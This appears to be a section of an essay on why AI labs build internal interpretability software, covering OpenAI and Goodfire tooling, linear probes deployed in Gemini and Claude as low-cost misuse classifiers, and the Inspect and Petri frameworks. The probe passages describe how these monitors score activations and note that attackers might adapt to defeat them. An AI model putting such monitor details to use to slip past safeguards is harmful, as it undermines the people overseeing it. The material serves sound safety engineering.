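OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard framework in 2020, so it should not have to translate its models before using TransformerLens or NNsight. If labs built their own tools mainly because of framework lock-in, OpenAI would be the lab most likely to use open ones.

In March 2024, OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, a tool for investigating why a small language model outputs one token instead of another. Users can switch off neurons, attention heads or autoencoder features without writing code. The release included OpenAI's own small library for running GPT-2, with hooks for reading activations, although TransformerLens had supported GPT-2 since 2022.

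None of the four reasons explains this well, because GPT-2 is small, its architecture and weights are public, and both libraries use PyTorch. OpenAI's researchers may have built the tool from code they already had, much as Google DeepMind used Mishax for Gemma 2.

Three months later, OpenAI published sparse autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 model, with example code that loaded the model using TransformerLens. The code turned off the library's centring of the weights that write to the residual stream, presumably because OpenAI had trained the autoencoders on activations from the original weights. OpenAI's researchers were willing to use an open library on an open-weight model, and knew it well enough to avoid one of its pitfalls.

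The accompanying paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by Gao and colleagues, also describes a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. OpenAI did not release software for reading GPT-4's activations. In late 2025, it published small models whose weights are mostly zero, which makes them easier to interpret, and again supplied its own code for running them. Supplying its own code was less surprising here than for GPT-2, because these models had an unusual design.

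| Work | Model | Software for reading or changing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sparse autoencoders, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet (closed) | Internal infrastructure |
| Anthropic's circuit tracing, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | Internal collection code |
| OpenAI's sparse autoencoders, 2024 | GPT-4 (closed) | Not released |
| Google DeepMind's probes, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | Internal infrastructure |
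| circuit-tracer, 2025 | Gemma, Llama and Qwen (open-weight) | TransformerLens or NNsight |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 (open-weight) | Mishax |
| Transformer Debugger, 2024 | GPT-2 (open-weight) | OpenAI's own library |
| OpenAI's autoencoder examples, 2024 | GPT-2 (open-weight) | TransformerLens |

Labs have studied all the closed models with internal or unreleased software, and the open-weight models with a mix of released and unreleased tools. OpenAI uses PyTorch but wrote its own tool even for GPT-2, which is evidence against framework lock-in as a general explanation. This evidence is limited because OpenAI has said little about the software it uses on its closed models.

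### Goodfire and secrecy

Goodfire, a well-funded company, used its own inference engine for DeepSeek R1 and a modified version of SGLang for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anyone can download the weights of both models, but they were too large for most open interpretability tools at the time.

Goodfire wrote its own circuit-tracing code for GPT-2 Small, which runs on a laptop, so model size can't explain the choice. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens, then studied how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire wrote its own version of Anthropic's algorithm for building and pruning the attribution graph, but displayed the result with Anthropic's open visualisation software.

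Goodfire may have had little choice but to write its own implementation of the algorithm. Hanna and colleagues say that no public implementation existed when they started circuit-tracer, and Goodfire could have begun its own around the same time. Goodfire used the visualisation software that was already available, so this looks like the ordinary engineering practice of building only what a team can't find elsewhere.

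A company can therefore have good reasons to write its own tools even when it has no secret model to protect. Secrecy may still matter at frontier labs, but the existence of an internal tool is not evidence that it does.

Most outside researchers have simpler needs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' survey of 184 papers found that they have mostly studied models far less capable than the best open-weight ones. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast episode recorded around the release of circuit-tracer, Ameisen described this as an advantage for newcomers, who can sometimes run a model on a MacBook. A tool for these users doesn't need to run on a cluster or work with a private inference engine.

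### Probes inside Gemini and Claude

Since 2025, labs have also been moving interpretability methods from research into their products. The main example is the linear probe, which can check a model's activations for signs of misuse while the model handles a user's request.

Probes need little computation because they reuse numbers the model has already produced. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion. The usual alternative, having a second language model read the conversation, can double the computation if that model is equally large.

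In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested linear probes and partly retrained copies of a model as safety classifiers that need little extra computation. Their best method added one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%. They warned that attackers might still defeat the new classifiers by adapting to them.

Anthropic then combined probes with a larger classifier. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the previous generation. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of harmless requests. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026),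 describes this test as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the results.

Evidence that Anthropic uses probes in its live products comes from slightly later. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag possible cyber misuse in real time. *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model's safeguards against cyber misuse relied on both probes and restricted access.

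Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini, explain why a simple probe is not enough. A basic linear probe averages its score over all the tokens in a text:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the activation vector for token j, and w is the probe's learned weight vector. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains a harmful 10-token passage in which each token scores +5, and every other token scores −1. The average is −0.994, so the probe misses the passage. Instead of averaging, the team's MultiMax probe computes several learned scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across the prompt, and adds those values, so harmless text cannot dilute the signal.

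They also tried sending only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending it about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Gemini.

### Why a deployed probe belongs in the serving software

A research tool can save activations and analyse them later, but a probe that may stop a response has to produce its score before the response reaches the user. The probe must therefore run in the software that serves the model.

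The limit on overhead is also much stricter. The slowdowns of around 50% to 60% that Yu and colleagues measured for PyTorch hooks and NNsight would be unacceptable in a system that is supposed to add only 1%. The comparison is a little unfair, because those tools copied whole activations to the CPU, while a probe only has to return a score. But computing that score with the least overhead requires making the probe an operation in the model's compiled program, which means changing the lab's own serving code.

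With a MultiMax probe, the serving software has to keep track of the highest scores so far for each user's request. If the inference engine splits a prompt into chunks, it has to carry these scores from one forward pass to the next without mixing up requests from different users. The software also has to send uncertain cases to a second classifier.

A new version of the model may represent the same information differently, so the lab has to test the probe again and perhaps retrain it. Ideally, the training activations come from the same software that serves the model, because two programs running the same mixture-of-experts model can select different experts for the same input.

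At Google, deployment involved a group called Gemini Introspection. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 of its members by name, more than twice the number of authors on their paper. Some may have made only small contributions, but the number of people suggests that putting a probe into Gemini took more than supplying a vector of weights.

Training probes is easier to separate from the serving software. Kramár and colleagues use TPUs to save activations to disk, then train probes on far fewer chips than a production Gemini model needs. They recommend this for probes that use a single layer. Anthropic's researchers recommend generating activations during training instead of saving them, because their probes use many layers. If one layer's activations take up 8 kilobytes per token, saving 60 layers would take nearly 500 kilobytes per token.

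An open library could in principle handle the training stage, especially if the lab has already saved the activations, but long prompts would still need specialised software. Google DeepMind had to write a custom loading system when it trained probes on long prompts. The system made its chips about five times more productive.

Labs may also use interventions in their products. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those models, says Anthropic planned to use hidden "steering" in a narrow set of cases to avoid helping with frontier model development. After strong criticism, it switched within 48 hours to visibly passing such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. In interpretability, steering usually means changing a model's activations. If Anthropic meant this, its serving software could already change activations as well as read them.

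Deployed probes are a good reason for labs to keep internal tools now, though they can't explain why Anthropic built Garcon in 2021. Once engineers have added fast, reliable access points to the serving software, researchers can use them too. An open library would have to connect to the same access points, so it would save less work than at a lab starting from scratch.

### Inspect, an outside tool that labs can use easily

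Labs use some outside software to study models. Anthropic's Petri, an open tool released in October 2025, uses AI agents to look for bad behaviour in other models. It runs on Inspect, an open framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluating what models can do and how they behave.

Inspect needs only a model's inputs and outputs. A typical evaluation sends the model a question, receives an answer and scores it. This works whether the model has 8 billion parameters or a trillion, and whether it runs in PyTorch or JAX. A lab with a private architecture can connect Inspect to the same kind of text interface that its customers use, so the evaluation software doesn't have to run on the same machines as the weights.

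Inspect therefore avoids the obstacles of scale, architecture and framework, and most of the security problem. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, which suggests that the company has no general objection to using outside research software. However, Petri is a public tool, so it is not evidence of what Anthropic uses for every internal evaluation.

The neuron experiment is impossible through such an interface, which gives no access to values inside the forward pass.

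### How coding agents change the choice

AI coding agents reduce the work needed both to adopt an open library and to write an internal one. Unlike the library's maintainers, an agent working inside the lab can read both the library and the lab's private engine, so it can write the code needed to connect them.

Agents can also write a replacement for the library. IRTK, the JAX toolkit that Claude Opus first wrote, copies the style of TransformerLens closely enough that loading GPT-2 looks almost the same:

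```python
model = irtk.HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
```

A coding agent could probably draft a tool of Garcon's size quickly. A lab could ask it to copy only the parts of an open library's interface that the lab's researchers need.

Overall, agents probably make internal tools more attractive. Adopting a library mainly saves a lab from writing the code, and that benefit shrinks as agents make code easier to write. A lab that uses a library still has to review each new version and adjust its own software when the library changes. Agents can help with both tasks, but an internal tool avoids much of this work.

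Ameisen said on the podcast that "having the research idea is not the hardest part", and that the most productive people test their ideas extremely quickly. If an agent can add a missing feature to an internal tool the same day, researchers have one less reason to look for an outside library.

Correctness is the best argument for continuing to use open libraries. Many people use them on many models and report mistakes, while an internal tool may have only one team of users. An agent can write code that runs normally but reads the wrong layer, and the tests it writes may repeat the mistake. Lin's team found incorrect results even in several public engines.

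A lab can reduce this risk by running its internal tool and an open library on the same open-weight model. If zeroing the same neuron in Llama changes the logits by different amounts in the two tools, beyond rounding differences, at least one of the tools is wrong. The lab can run this test on a machine that holds none of its own models.
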